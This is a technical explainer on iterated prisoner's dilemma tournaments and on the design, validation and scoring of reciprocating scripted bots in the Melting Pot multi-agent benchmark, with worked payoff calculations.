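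Knight and colleagues used the library to test how Axelrod's second tournament would have turned out with other entrants. They added 209 newer strategies to the original 63 in every combination of one, two, three or four. Tit-for-tat remained the most frequent winner, taking 85% of the tournaments with one addition, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four, because most of the field was still the original 63 programs, against which it did well. When all 272 strategies played together, the best of the original entries was Borufsen's, in 16th place. With the original field and 1% noise, tit-for-tat also finished behind Borufsen's entry, which came tenth.

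Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament, a similar case, featured zero-determinant strategies, which are memory-one rules that force a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. Some are extortionate and others generous. A few did well in that small field, but Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, note that the result has not generally held since. When Knight and colleagues added Stewart and Plotkin's strategies to Axelrod's second tournament, a generous zero-determinant strategy won with a score of 2.834 and tit-for-tat came fourth with 2.812. The other zero-determinant strategies were scattered through the ranking.

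How well a strategy does depends on the tournament's rules as well as its entrants. Glynatsi and colleagues report that Amnon Rapoport, Darryl Seale and Andrew Colman (2015) varied the format, the criterion for winning and the payoffs, and found that tit-for-tat did worse under some of these conditions. Glynatsi and colleagues also ran about 45,600 tournaments of their own, each with a random selection from 195 strategies, and found that no strategy did well in every type of tournament.

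### Strategies trained to win

Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the library as a training ground. They trained several kinds of strategy, which differ in how they store the past:

- A lookup table prescribes a move for each combination of the opponent's opening moves, the opponent's latest moves and the player's own latest moves. With two moves of each kind, the table has 2⁶ = 64 entries. A variant called Gambler stores probabilities of cooperating instead of fixed moves.
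- A finite state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, such as 4 or 16. The current state and the opponent's last move determine its next move and its next state.
- A hidden Markov model works similarly, but chooses both its moves and its next state at random, with learned probabilities.
- A small neural network receives 17 features of the match, including each player's total defections, and outputs a move.

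For most strategy types, the researchers used an evolutionary algorithm. It played each of 40 candidates against the training opponents many times, kept the ten best and filled the other 30 places by recombining and mutating those ten. It repeated this for 500 generations. For Gambler, the researchers used particle swarm optimization, which moves a group of candidate settings towards the best ones found so far. Unlike Q-learning, neither method updated a strategy after each round.

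The main tournament had 176 strategies and 200 rounds per match, and Harper and colleagues repeated it 50,000 times. Trained strategies took the first 11 places. A lookup table led with an average score of 2.955 per round, followed by a hidden Markov model (2.954) and a 16-state machine (2.952). The best strategy designed by a person was DBS (2.857), which builds a model of its opponent. Tit-for-tat won none of the 50,000 tournaments.

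The leading strategies never defected first, cooperated fully with one another and exploited weaker opponents. They outscored their opponents in relatively few matches. The winning lookup table did so in about 48 of its 175 matches. The unconditional defector did so in about 162, but was not among the top 15 by score.

With 5% noise, DBS came first with a score of 2.573, followed by a neural network and a state machine, both trained with noise. The lookup table that had won without noise dropped out of the top 15. Its memory of recent play covers only two rounds, which is often too little to tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one. DBS did not win at 1% noise, so the ranking also depends on the error rate.

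### Training opponents and test opponents

The trained strategies mostly faced opponents they had trained against. Harper and colleagues describe the training opponents as a subset of the library but do not report a separate score against the rest. Most training used an earlier version of the library that lacked DBS and several other strategies, so a few tournament opponents happened to be new. The tournament therefore shows that the method can find strategies that fit a known pool very well, but it doesn't measure the generalization gap.

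To measure one, the researchers would have had to set some opponents aside before training and score the strategies on those alone. A fair split has to hold out whole families of similar players, because a random split would put near-copies on both sides. The library's 176 players include five settings of generous tit-for-tat, five players that cooperate at random with different probabilities, and ten that follow whichever move the opponent has made more often. One player combines a team of 173 others. The split also needs a third group of opponents for choosing among candidates, because selecting a strategy by its held-out score in effect trains it on the held-out set.

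Two later studies partly test whether the trained strategies generalize. Glynatsi and colleagues ran tournaments among randomly selected strategies. Harper's group had trained ten of the 15 best strategies in the standard tournaments, so their success did not depend on one particular mix of opponents, but the opponents still came from the same library. The 272-strategy tournament by Knight and colleagues is closer to a held-out test, because it included Axelrod's 63 original entries. Harper's list of players credits only two strategies by name to Axelrod's tournament, so the trained strategies had probably not met most of the 63 before. The trained strategies took 11 of the first 13 places. However, library strategies made up three quarters of the pool, and the ranking does not separate results against old opponents from results against new ones.

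Recent work still trains and ranks strategies on chosen pools. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* trains Q-learners against classic and heuristic opponents. It reports a two-round strategy that earns higher payoffs against nearly all the strategies studied.

### Higher scores with less reciprocity

Vincent and Fryer (2021), in *Top Score in Axelrod Tournament*, aimed to top the library's ranking. Vincent first wrote finite state machines by hand. The better of two early designs had ten states and copied the average cooperation rates of the library's top 80 players. Fifty generations of evolution took it into the top five, and a further 500 produced an eight-state machine that came first. Two of its states were unreachable, and the six-state version without them also came first in the full library, scoring 2.844 against the runner-up's 2.828.

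Before that machine joined, a neural network ranked first in the full library, and a lookup table ranked first in the version without slow-running strategies. As in Harper's study, the library was used for both training and ranking.

Vincent and Fryer give cooperation rates for six of their machines, from which one can calculate Han and colleagues' reciprocity contrast (1 for tit-for-tat). The table shows the three machines whose scores they also report.

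| Machine | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Reciprocity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First handwritten design | 100% | 74% | 100% | 0% | 0.63 | 2.569 |
| Second handwritten design | 100% | 40% | 84% | 46% | 0.49 | 2.702 |
| After 50 generations | 93% | 26% | 22% | 37% | 0.26 | 2.855 |

Among these three, the score rises as reciprocity falls. Evolution changed play most after DC, when the machine has just exploited a cooperative partner. The handwritten version usually then went back to cooperating, while the evolved one usually defected again. The other three machines, all handwritten, came 57th, 58th and 96th with contrasts of 0.75, 0.74 and 0.59. The pattern is therefore not exact across all six, although the two highest-placed machines have the lowest contrasts. These are only a few related machines, and their rates are averages over very different opponents. Even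 so, a higher rank did not require more reciprocity.

The much larger data set of Glynatsi and colleagues shows the same trend for this outcome. In standard tournaments, strategies that cooperated more often after CC tended to place higher. Cooperating after DC is part of reciprocity, since it rewards a partner who cooperated while one was defecting, but strategies that did so more often tended to place slightly lower. The correlation between cooperating after DC and a worse rank was 0.13 in standard tournaments and 0.41 in tournaments with both noise and random endings.

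Harper and colleagues trained a memory-one strategy, Gambler, that cooperates with probability 1 after CC, 0.52 after CD, 0 after DC and 0.12 after DD. It came tenth of 176 strategies. Suppose its partner defects once and then cooperates steadily. About half the time, Gambler cooperates on the next move and mutual cooperation resumes. Otherwise it defects and, because it never cooperates after DC, keeps defecting for as long as the partner cooperates. A tit-for-tat partner would retaliate, making further defection less rewarding, but a lenient partner gives Gambler 5 points a round. Gambler's reciprocity contrast is 0.18, and its persistence, the tendency to repeat its own last move, is 0.70.

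When Harper and colleagues restricted a lookup table to fixed responses and one round of memory, training produced the one-round form of grim trigger, which never returns to cooperation after it defects against a cooperating partner. Such strategies use a partner's response to a defection to identify which partners they can exploit. Longer memories allow finer distinctions. For example, the winning lookup table stores the opponent's first two moves for the whole match, which can help it tell library strategies apart. If an unfamiliar opponent opens like one from training, the table may then respond with moves suited to the training opponent.

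### Recognition by opening moves

Some strategies go further and cooperate only with partners that give a signal. A handshake strategy opens with a fixed sequence, such as C then D, and cooperates afterwards only if its partner played the same sequence. In a ten-round game, it averages 2.8 points per round against a copy of itself and 4.8 against an unconditional cooperator. Against tit-for-tat it averages 1.6 and tit-for-tat averages 1.1, even though tit-for-tat cooperated until the handshake strategy defected.

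In a pool of only handshakers and tit-for-tat players, with self-matches included, the handshakers outscore the tit-for-tat players once they exceed about 45% of the pool. Handshakers cooperate with one another almost all the time, but a partner's cooperation doesn't influence them unless the partner also plays the right opening.

Harper and colleagues found that training can produce such signals without hand-coding. They trained some strategies for success in a Moran process, a model of evolution in which players reproduce in proportion to their scores until one type takes over the population. Two of these strategies learned a handshake, because a strategy in this process gains by helping its copies and harming everyone else. In the ordinary tournament, both ranked in the top 15 by number of opponents outscored, but neither ranked in the top 15 by average payoff.

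A team that may enter many programs can use recognition to win on average payoff too. At a 2004 tournament for the 20th anniversary of Axelrod's, researchers from the University of Southampton entered a large group of programs that identified one another by their opening moves. When two of them recognized each other, one cooperated while the other defected, and the programs that defected took the top places. If a quarter of the pool gives a program 5 a round and it averages 2.4 against the others, its overall score is 3.05, which is more than it could earn by always cooperating.

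## Building scripted reciprocators for games played out in space and time

A tit-for-tat bot for the iterated prisoner's dilemma needs one line of code, because its partner's last move was either "cooperate" or "defect". In a grid world, players walk around, pick things up and get in one another's way, and no single action means "defect". A scripted partner therefore needs one part to assess the other player's behavior and another to carry out a reply, which can take dozens of steps. A bug in either part can be mistaken for a flaw in the agent being tested.

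Many such bots belong to Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of multi-player games and held-out partners. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, partly to save labour. They argue that building a new test environment is like writing a new computer game, whereas adding a new partner changes the task in an existing game. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) more than doubled the number of substrates, Melting Pot's term for game worlds without their players, and described how they built the bots.

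### Inventories that set a mixed strategy

In Melting Pot's "in the matrix" games, players collect resources that stand for the moves of a matrix game. In the prisoner's dilemma version, green resources stand for cooperation and red ones for defection. When one player hits the other with an "interaction beam", the game rewards both based on what the two are carrying.

The underlying payoffs are the familiar 5, 3, 1 and 0, but an inventory counts as a mixed strategy, meaning a probability for each move. A player holding g green and d red resources cooperates with probability g/(g + d), its cooperate share. The game doesn't draw moves at random; it pays each player the average it would earn if both did. With x for the player's own cooperate share and y for its partner's, the payoff is

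3xy + 5(1 − x)y + (1 − x)(1 − y) = 1 + 4y − x − xy

Every player starts with one resource of each kind. Suppose one player collects five green and one red, and the other does the reverse. Their inventories become (6, 2) and (2, 6), which give cooperate shares of 3/4 and 1/4. The mostly green player earns 1 + 1 − 0.75 − 0.1875, or about 1.06. The mostly red player earns 1 + 3 − 0.25 − 0.1875, or about 3.56. In the ordinary game, a cooperator facing a defector would earn 0 and the defector would earn 5.

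Because of the starting resources, nobody can play a pure strategy. A player that collects only green has a cooperate share of 0.67 after one resource, 0.86 after five and 0.89 after seven. Several bots aim to collect at least five or seven before interacting, which commits them strongly to one choice. The table shows the payoffs when each player has collected five resources of a single colour.

| | Partner collects green | Partner collects red |
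|---|---|---|
| **Player collects green** | 2.84, 2.84 | 0.59, 4.16 |
| **Player collects red** | 4.16, 0.59 | 1.41, 1.41 |

This is still a prisoner's dilemma, with smaller differences between the outcomes.

In the two-player version, both players leave the game for five steps after an interaction and return with one resource of each kind. An episode lasts at least 1,000 steps and then has a 10% chance of ending after every further 100, so it averages 2,000 steps. Agapiou and colleagues report that trained players usually interact more than 50 times per episode, so one round of the dilemma takes roughly 40 steps or fewer.

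Players can't see each other's inventories. They can watch what the partner picks up while it is in view, or calculate the partner's cooperate share y from their own share x and payoff r, using y = (r − 1 + x)/(4 − x). For the player that earned 1.06 with a share of 3/4, this gives 1/4. In principle, an agent could reciprocate without seeing its partner collect anything, although it would have to learn this relationship from experience.

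### Where to draw the line for defection

A bot that plays tit-for-tat or grim trigger has to decide from the partner's cooperate share whether the partner cooperated or defected. One half is the obvious threshold, because a share below it means the partner carried more red than green. In the example, the player with a share of 1/4 falls well below it.

Another option is to count the partner as defecting only if the bot does no better than it would under mutual defection. A bot that has collected five green resources earns more than the mutual-defection payoff of 1.41 as long as its partner's green share is above 0.40. By that standard, a partner that collects four green and five red has not defected, although its green share is only 0.45.

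A stricter threshold would make the bot punish partners that were trying to cooperate. A partner that collects five green resources and steps on one red along the way has a share of 0.75. If the bot zaps a partner that has collected only one green resource, the partner's share is 0.67, which is low because the bot interacted too soon. With a threshold of 0.8, both partners count as defectors, and a one-strike grim-trigger bot would punish them for the rest of the episode.

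A lenient line lets a partner exploit the bot. Suppose the line is one half and the bot always collects five green resources while it is cooperating. A partner that collects four green and three red has a share of 5/9 and escapes punishment. It earns 3.40 instead of the 2.84 it would get from five green, and it can repeat this every round. The bot's payoff falls from 2.84 to 1.89. A test scored by the agent's own payoff would rank this agent above a full cooperator.

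A k-strikes rule is a partial compromise because it lets the tester draw a strict line and still tolerate a few accidents. But in a game of 50 rounds, even rare accidents will eventually use up the strikes unless old strikes expire.

### The Puppet method

Once a bot has decided how to treat its partner, it has to walk to the right resources, collect enough of them and find that partner. Hand-coding all of these movements is laborious, and a single reward function may not describe behaviour that depends on what the partner does. Agapiou and colleagues therefore divide the work between a trained network and a hand-written rule, in a method they call Puppet.

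1. The designers choose a set of events in the game that can serve as goals, such as collecting a green resource or cleaning a river.
2. They train one network in the game while the current goal switches at random intervals. The network receives a reward for following whichever goal is active.
3. They write a short program that selects the goal during a test. It consists of statements of the form "if this event happens, activate that behaviour".
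4. In the test, the program watches for events and selects a goal, and the network chooses the movements.

The network receives the goal as an extra input. First, it turns the goal g into a list of numbers e(g), called an embedding, which enters the network's memory layer together with what the bot sees. The network also produces several candidate policies π_z, each giving a probability for every action a in view of the observation x. It mixes them as follows:

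π(a | x) = Σ α_z(e) π_z(a | x)

A softmax computes the weights α_z from the embedding, so they are positive and sum to 1. The network learns how to mix the policies for each goal, with no policy assigned to a goal in advance, so two goals can share skills such as walking around an obstacle. It keeps a separate estimate of future reward for each goal.

Switching goals at random during training prepares the network to change goals mid-episode. A network that had only collected green for whole episodes might be poor at starting on red from wherever it was.

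The table lists hand-written rules for three kinds of bot. In the first two, "collect" means gathering several resources of that colour and then interacting.

| Bot | Starting goal | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Collect green | After each interaction, collect red if the partner's cooperate share was below the line. Otherwise collect green. |
| k-strikes grim trigger | Collect green | After each interaction, add a strike if the partner's share was below the line. After k strikes, collect red for the rest of the episode. |
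| Conditional cleaner | Eat apples | Clean the river while at least m other players are cleaning. Otherwise eat apples. |

The cleaner plays Clean Up, a seven-player game in which apples stop growing if the river becomes too dirty. Cleaning earns no direct reward and takes a player away from the apples. Agapiou and colleagues use m = 2 for an ordinary reciprocator and m = 3 for a "suspicious" one. A "nice" version cleans for the first 200 steps whatever the others do.

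The bot's designer must also decide what "are cleaning" means. A player cleaning the river spends some steps walking and turning, so a rule based only on the current step would often miss the cleaning. The rule has to count cleaning over a window of recent steps, and a longer window makes the bot slower to detect that someone has stopped.

A rule can also be reciprocal for one bot but not for a group. If five suspicious bots are all cleaning, each sees four others at work, so they continue even if the visitors do nothing. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge that visitors can safely free-ride once they have got the bots cleaning. They say this takes at least three visitors, but the scenario has only two, who could not meet the threshold unless a bot was also cleaning.

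In Coins, the judgement is easier because picking up a coin of the other player's colour clearly harms that player. Melting Pot's generous reciprocator tolerates occasional lapses, but if the partner takes three of its coins within any 150 steps, it collects coins of both colours for the next 150 steps. A harsh version does the same for 100 steps after losing a single coin.

As stated, the generous bot's rule never punishes an agent that takes no more than two of the bot's coins in any 150-step window. Each of those coins earns the agent a point, so this limited exploitation raises its score as long as it doesn't miss too many of its own coins while fetching them. Agapiou and colleagues, however, write that an agent does best against this bot by collecting only its own coins. An agent that learns to take a few of the bot's coins is responding correctly to the bot, and a tester who expected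 full cooperation would misread the result.

### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Lerer and Peysakhovich's approximate Markov tit-for-tat doesn't need a list of harmful events, because it responds to the partner's accumulated gain from deviating.

1. Before the test, train a cooperative policy to maximize the two players' combined reward and a defecting policy in which each player maximizes its own.
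2. Begin by following the cooperative policy, with a running total of zero.
3. After each of the partner's actions, simulate the game forward from that action and from the action the cooperative policy would have chosen. Let both players follow the cooperative policy from then on in both simulations.
4. Subtract the partner's expected reward in the cooperative simulation from its expected reward in the other, and add the difference to the total.
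5. When the total passes a threshold, follow the defecting policy for long enough to cost the partner more than it gained. Then reset the total and return to cooperation.

In Coins, taking one of the bot's coins earns the partner about one point more than leaving it alone. With a threshold of 2.5, the bot would start to retaliate after about three coins. Melting Pot's generous bot also waits for three, but it counts only those taken within 150 steps. The running total has no such window, so the first bot would still eventually punish a partner that takes one coin every 100 steps.

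With a long memory, small errors can add up. If the simulations overestimate the partner's gain by an average of 0.01 per step, the total reaches 2.5 after 250 steps even if the partner has done nothing wrong. The threshold gives some protection against random errors, which partly cancel out, but not against a consistent bias.

The method also measures the partner's gain and not the bot's loss, so a partner that harms the bot without benefiting itself adds nothing to the total. This makes sense if the aim is to make defection unprofitable, but it leaves the bot without a defence against spite. Melting Pot has bots that respond spitefully by specifically targeting the partner's coins for 50 or 75 steps before returning to ordinary defection. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat would not necessarily punish this behaviour.

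Eccles and colleagues identify further limits. The bot needs a model of the game that it can run forward, and training the cooperative policy requires access to the other player's rewards. Games with more than two players may have many equally good ways to cooperate. In Clean Up, for example, the group does well if some players clean while others eat, so a bot that has learned one division of labour might treat a different one as defection. Switching between two fixed policies also makes it hard to match a partner that cooperates partially.

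### A reciprocator that learns what niceness is

Eccles and colleagues train "imitators" alongside a selfish agent, the "innovator", and reward them more the more closely their niceness matches the innovator's. One version uses a hand-written measure of niceness. In Coins, it counts how often a player has taken the other's coins, giving less weight to older instances. In Cleanup, their version of the river game, it counts the waste a player has removed.

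The choice of measure is less obvious in Harvest, where apples grow back more slowly when few others are nearby. Each apple a player eats is scored by the number of neighbouring apples, up to three, so a player that picks isolated apples appears less nice than one that picks from a full patch.

The other version learns its measure with a "niceness network":

1. Train the network to estimate V(s), the discounted reward the imitator can expect when the innovator is in situation s.
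2. Also train it to estimate Q(s, a), the reward the imitator can expect when the innovator takes action a in that situation.
3. Define the niceness of the action as Q(s, a) − V(s). An action that leaves the imitator better off than usual has a positive value, and a harmful one has a negative value.
4. Add up the niceness of a player's past actions, multiplying each by a factor γ for every step since it took place.
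5. Do this for both players, and subtract the squared difference between the two sums from the imitator's reward, after scaling it.

The factor γ controls forgiveness. An offence loses half its weight after 69 steps at γ = 0.99, and in fewer than seven at γ = 0.9. In this version of Coins, perfect cooperation yields about 50 coins over 500 steps, or one every ten. At γ = 0.9, an offence would therefore have lost most of its weight before the next coin appeared.

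The network learns only from what the innovator does, but the imitator also uses it to assess actions of its own. That works only if the players have the same actions, observations and payoffs. For Coins, Eccles and colleagues swapped the coin colours in the innovator's observations so that the two roles matched. They also penalized imitators for choosing actions that the innovator rarely takes, because the network's estimates for those actions are unreliable.

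Both versions produced more cooperation in Coins than selfish training did, but neither reached the near-perfect cooperation that Lerer and Peysakhovich reported. Eccles and colleagues think Lerer and Peysakhovich's method did better because it switches between two distinct policies, which gives a clearer response to defection. They rebuilt the game for their own experiments, so they didn't compare the scores numerically.

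A trained imitator used as a test partner also may not match the niceness of a stranger who behaves in ways the innovator did not. The niceness network shapes the imitator's reward during training, but during a test the imitator just follows the policy it has learned. If the innovator had become steadily cooperative by the end of training, the imitator might have had little recent practice in responding to defection. Testers therefore have to measure how an imitator behaves, whereas they can read a Puppet bot's rule directly.

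### Checking a bot before using it

A tester can validate a bot by treating it as the agent under test and pairing it with partners whose behaviour is known. A tit-for-tat bot should score close to 1 on Han and colleagues' reciprocity contrast and close to 0 on persistence and matching. Even a good overall score may not show which part of the bot is at fault, so it helps to test judgement and execution separately. The tester can run the rule on known inventories and count its wrong verdicts, then give the network a fixed goal and count how often it succeeds.

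Suppose a tit-for-tat bot reaches the wrong verdict with probability f and, independently, carries out the wrong reply with probability e. Its degree of reciprocity is then (1 − 2f)(1 − 2e). If both error rates are 5%, this is 0.81. If both are 15%, it is 0.49, just below the 1/2 needed to make cooperation worthwhile with Baker's payoffs, even though each part of the bot works correctly 85% of the time.

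Eccles and colleagues tested their niceness network on 100 episodes of Coins. Its average estimate was −0.35 when the innovator took the imitator's coin, −0.004 when it took its own and 0.007 when it took no coin. On average, the network distinguished the harmful action from the harmless ones. In an example they show, the network also gave negative values to moves towards the imitator's coin. That could provide an early warning, but a player who was only passing by would get the same values.

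In Cleanup, they also measured how much the players influenced one another, using the strength of the internal connections in a separate network trained to predict everyone's actions. With hand-written niceness, the innovator's influence on imitators was 0.97, compared with 0.30 in the other direction. With the learned measure of niceness, the values were 0.35 and 0.21. Selfish agents had an influence of 0.27 on one another, so the evidence is much stronger for the hand-written version. The influence measure also doesn't distinguish copying a partner from doing the opposite, so a bot that did the opposite could score just as high.

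Removing parts of the method gave more direct evidence of what caused cooperation. Imitators that only copied the innovator's policy, without any reward for matching niceness, did no better in Cleanup than selfish agents. Keeping the niceness reward but removing the penalty for unusual actions made results vary more between training runs. In another experiment, copies of a cooperative innovator continued training together without imitators. Cleaning and rewards soon fell, which indicates that the imitators had been sustaining cooperation.

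Designers can also test a bot against a selfish learner, as Lerer and Peysakhovich did in Coins. Agapiou and colleagues trained "exploiters", selfish agents that learned in the test scenario itself, to estimate the highest achievable score. The same procedure can reveal loopholes in a reciprocator, such as coins that a partner can take in each time window without being punished.

When an exploiter does badly, the result is hard to interpret, because the learner may be weak or the partners may be impossible to exploit. In five scenarios of a repeated rock-paper-scissors game, the standard exploiter did no better than an agent that moved at random. An exploiter with a different architecture did well against the same partners, so the first failure was due to the learner.

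Other researchers reuse these bots, so an undetected fault can affect work beyond the original experiments. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024), for instance, tests agents built on language models in the same repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairing them with grim-trigger and tit-for-tat bots from Melting Pot.

### How a faulty bot distorts the result

Mistaking cooperation for defection does the most damage when the punishment is permanent. Suppose a one-strike grim-trigger bot makes this mistake in 2% of interactions. Over 50 interactions, it will wrongly punish a steady cooperator in 64% of episodes. Averaged over all episodes, it will defect in 18 of the 50 interactions. A two-strikes bot with the same error rate will wrongly trigger punishment in 26% of episodes.

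This fault can also make two agents score differently when they would score the same against a faultless bot. With five resources collected per round, an agent that always cooperates and one that plays tit-for-tat would both average 2.84 against a faultless grim-trigger bot. Against the faulty bot, the first averages 2.02 and the second 2.31, because tit-for-tat stops cooperating after the bot starts defecting. Part of the score then depends on how the agent responds to a defector, even though the test appears to measure how it treats a reciprocator.

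A bot that reacts slowly is a weaker deterrent. With the same payoffs, a grim-trigger bot that retaliates in the next round makes cooperation worthwhile if the discount factor per round is at least 0.48. If the bot waits one more round, the factor must be at least 0.69. The baseline agents of Agapiou and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99 per step, which comes to 0.67 over a 40-step round. An exploiter trained with that factor would get a higher discounted return by defecting against the slower bot, even though cooperating would earn it more points over the episode.

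Delay can also lead two reciprocators to retaliate against each other. If one agent defects once by mistake, a late punishment arrives after it has resumed cooperating. A tit-for-tat agent treats that punishment as a new defection and retaliates. Anyone who compares each move only with the one before it will see both players defecting without provocation.

When a bot is bad at collecting resources, cooperation looks less valuable than it should. If an agent with five green resources meets a cooperative bot that has collected only one, the agent earns 2.24 instead of 2.84. The bot is trying to cooperate, but the agent gets a smaller reward for cooperating and less evidence that its partner is cooperative.

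Even skilful bots can interfere with an agent's attempt to reciprocate. In one eight-player prisoner's dilemma scenario, seven bots collect green resources, which often run out. Agapiou and colleagues note that this makes it hard to score well by cooperating. An agent that finds an empty patch and interacts while carrying too little green will have a low cooperate share, even if it was trying to cooperate.

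## Reciprocating background populations in Melting Pot

Melting Pot tests agents against its held-out bots under fixed rules, so researchers using different training methods can compare results. Many of the bots reciprocate, but the main score is the reward the agents under test receive, and against some partners an agent gets the most reward by exploiting them.

### The protocol

A Melting Pot scenario combines a substrate (the game world without its players) with a background population of bots. The agents under test are the focal population. Researchers can train these agents on the substrate by any method and for any length of time, provided the agents never meet the background bots. During training, researchers may also show an agent the other players' observations and rewards. Leibo and colleagues, who set out the protocol in 2021, warn that a policy relying on this information will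 generalize poorly, because agents will not have it during testing.

The agents stop learning before the test begins, so an agent can reciprocate only within an episode, by using its network's memory to respond to what its partner does. Leibo and colleagues add that agents will do well only if they explored behaviour similar to the bots' during self-play.

In resident mode, focal players outnumber the bots, and the scenario tests whether the group keeps cooperating when a few strangers are present. In visitor mode, the bots are the majority, and the scenario often tests whether a newcomer can learn their conventions. The two-player prisoner's dilemma has one player of each kind, so it belongs to neither mode.

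The main score is the focal per-capita return, the average return per focal player. If m of the players are focal and Rᵢ is the total reward that player i can expect in an episode, the score is

(1/m) Σ Rᵢ, summed over the focal players only.

The score excludes the bots' rewards. The test draws each focal player independently from the trained group, so the same agent may fill several places. A group therefore can't rely on a fixed division of labour, such as one member that always cleans the river.

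The first version of Melting Pot also had a "universalization" test, in which copies of one agent fill every place, so there are no held-out partners. Leibo and colleagues note that both cooperative agents and tit-for-tat agents would do well on this test in the prisoner's dilemma, so, like any self-play score, it can't distinguish between them.

### Rescaled scores

Raw returns vary widely between games, so researchers rescale them before averaging. The usual reference points are a random agent, which picks its actions by chance, and an exploiter, a selfish agent trained on the test scenario itself:

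score = (agent's return − random agent's return) / (exploiter's return − random agent's return)

Agapiou and colleagues scale scores so that the lowest return in their comparison is 0 and the highest is 1. These are often, but not always, the returns of the random agent and the exploiter. If a study instead always assigns 0 to the random agent and 1 to the exploiter, other agents can score below 0 or above 1. For example, *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a score of 1.63 for its best agent in an apple-harvesting game. Leibo and colleagues had already found that exploiters can do badly in this type of game, because they pursue their own reward when success requires everyone to show restraint.

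The lower reference point can mislead too. If the random agent scores −100 and the exploiter 20, an agent that earns nothing gets a normalized score of 0.83. Agapiou and colleagues describe this problem in Coins, where the random agent's return was so negative that all their trained agents appeared to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent outscored every trained agent because it stayed out of the bots' way.

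### The ten two-player scenarios

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has ten scenarios, numbered from 0.

| Scenario | Partner | What it asks of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either a constant cooperator or a constant defector | Find out which, and respond accordingly |
| 1 | Constant cooperator | Cooperate, or exploit the partner for a higher return |
| 2 | Constant defector | Stop cooperating quickly |
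| 3 | One-strike grim trigger | Never defect first |
| 4 | Two-strikes grim trigger | Cooperate, although one defection would go unpunished |
| 5 | Tit-for-tat | Cooperate, and forgive if a cycle of retaliation starts |
| 6 | Tit-for-tat that occasionally defects unprovoked | Forgive repeatedly |
| 7 | Cooperates for a while, then defects | Withdraw established cooperation |
| 8 | Defects until punished, then plays tit-for-tat | Punish, then return to cooperation |
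| 9 | As in 8, but with occasional unprovoked defections | Punish, return to cooperation and forgive |

To work out idealized scores, suppose that an episode has 50 encounters and that every inventory holds a single colour, so the payoffs are exactly 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Strict reciprocity lowers an agent's score in Scenario 6. If the tit-for-tat bot makes one unprovoked defection, in encounter 11, an agent that always cooperates loses 3 points and finishes with 147. A tit-for-tat agent retaliates, and the two then take turns defecting until the end, so the agent finishes with 130. A grim-trigger agent finishes with 73. The unconditional cooperator scores highest because it is the only one of the three that ignores the defection.

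In scenario 8, an agent that always cooperates earns nothing, because the bot keeps defecting unless it is punished. A tit-for-tat agent punishes the bot but may not benefit much from doing so. Suppose one punishment is enough to switch the bot to tit-for-tat. The agent cooperates in the first encounter and earns 0, then retaliates in the second and earns 1. If the bot begins its tit-for-tat phase by cooperating, the agent is still retaliating for the previous defection, so the two take turns defecting and the agent totals 121. If the bot begins by copying the agent's last move, both defect to the end and the agent totals 49. An agent that punishes once and then always cooperates would total 145 in the first case and 142 in the second.

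Agapiou and colleagues advise agents to resume cooperation once they have verified that the bot is consistently cooperating. That works if the bot makes the first cooperative move. If the bot copies the agent, both will keep defecting until the agent risks cooperating with a partner that is still defecting. The risk is small, because cooperating with a committed defector loses the agent one point, while a successful attempt raises its payoff from 1 to 3 in every later encounter.

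Scenario 7 is harder to interpret. If the bot switches after 25 encounters, tit-for-tat and grim trigger each score 99 and an unconditional cooperator scores 75, so the scenario rewards agents for withdrawing cooperation. But an agent that defected from the start would earn 150.

### Totals over 50 encounters

The next table combines four partners from the list: a cooperator, a defector, a one-strike grim trigger and a noiseless tit-for-tat player.

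| Agent | Cooperator | Defector | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 150 | 0 | 150 | 150 | 450 |
| Always defect | 250 | 50 | 54 | 54 | 408 |
| Tit-for-tat | 150 | 49 | 150 | 150 | 499 |

Tit-for-tat wins, and a grim-trigger agent would get exactly the same scores. As in Axelrod's tournaments, the ranking depends on which other agents are in the pool.

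| Partners | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 450 | 408 | **499** |
| One of each, plus a second cooperator | 600 | **658** | 649 |
| One of each, plus a second defector | 450 | 458 | **548** |
| One of each, without the defector | **450** | 358 | **450** |

Adding a second unconditional cooperator to the suite puts always defect first. Always defect scores 100 points more than tit-for-tat with each unconditional cooperator, 1 more with each defector, and 96 fewer with each grim-trigger or tit-for-tat partner. It therefore wins whenever the suite has at least as many unconditional cooperators as reciprocators. If the suite has no defector, the unconditional cooperator and the reciprocator tie.

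Rescaling can also change how policies rank. Suppose the random agent earns nothing and each exploiter finds the best reply to its partner, earning 250, 50, 150 and 150. With one partner of each kind, the average rescaled scores are 0.65 for always cooperate, 0.68 for always defect and 0.90 for tit-for-tat. The constant defector ranks above the unconditional cooperator, although its total return is 42 points lower, because rescaling gives the four scenarios equal weight. Losing 50 points against the defector therefore counts as much as losing 150 against a reciprocator.

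### When it pays to test a cooperative partner

An agent maximizing its return must decide whether to defect against a partner that has always cooperated. The partner may be an unconditional cooperator, which the agent could exploit for 5 points per encounter, or a grim-trigger player, which would punish a defection for the rest of the episode. The two play identically until someone defects, so the agent can't tell them apart by continuing to cooperate.

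Let q be the probability that the partner is an unconditional cooperator, and let it otherwise be a one-strike grim trigger. Steady cooperation earns 150 in either case. Defecting from the start earns 250 against the cooperator and 54 against grim trigger, for an average of

250q + 54(1 − q) = 54 + 196q

This exceeds 150 when q is above 96/196, or about 0.49. Over n encounters the threshold is (n − 2)/(2(n − 1)), which is 0.44 for ten encounters and approaches 1/2 as n grows. Impure inventories change the threshold only slightly. If both players collect five resources of one colour for each encounter, it is 0.51 over 50 encounters.

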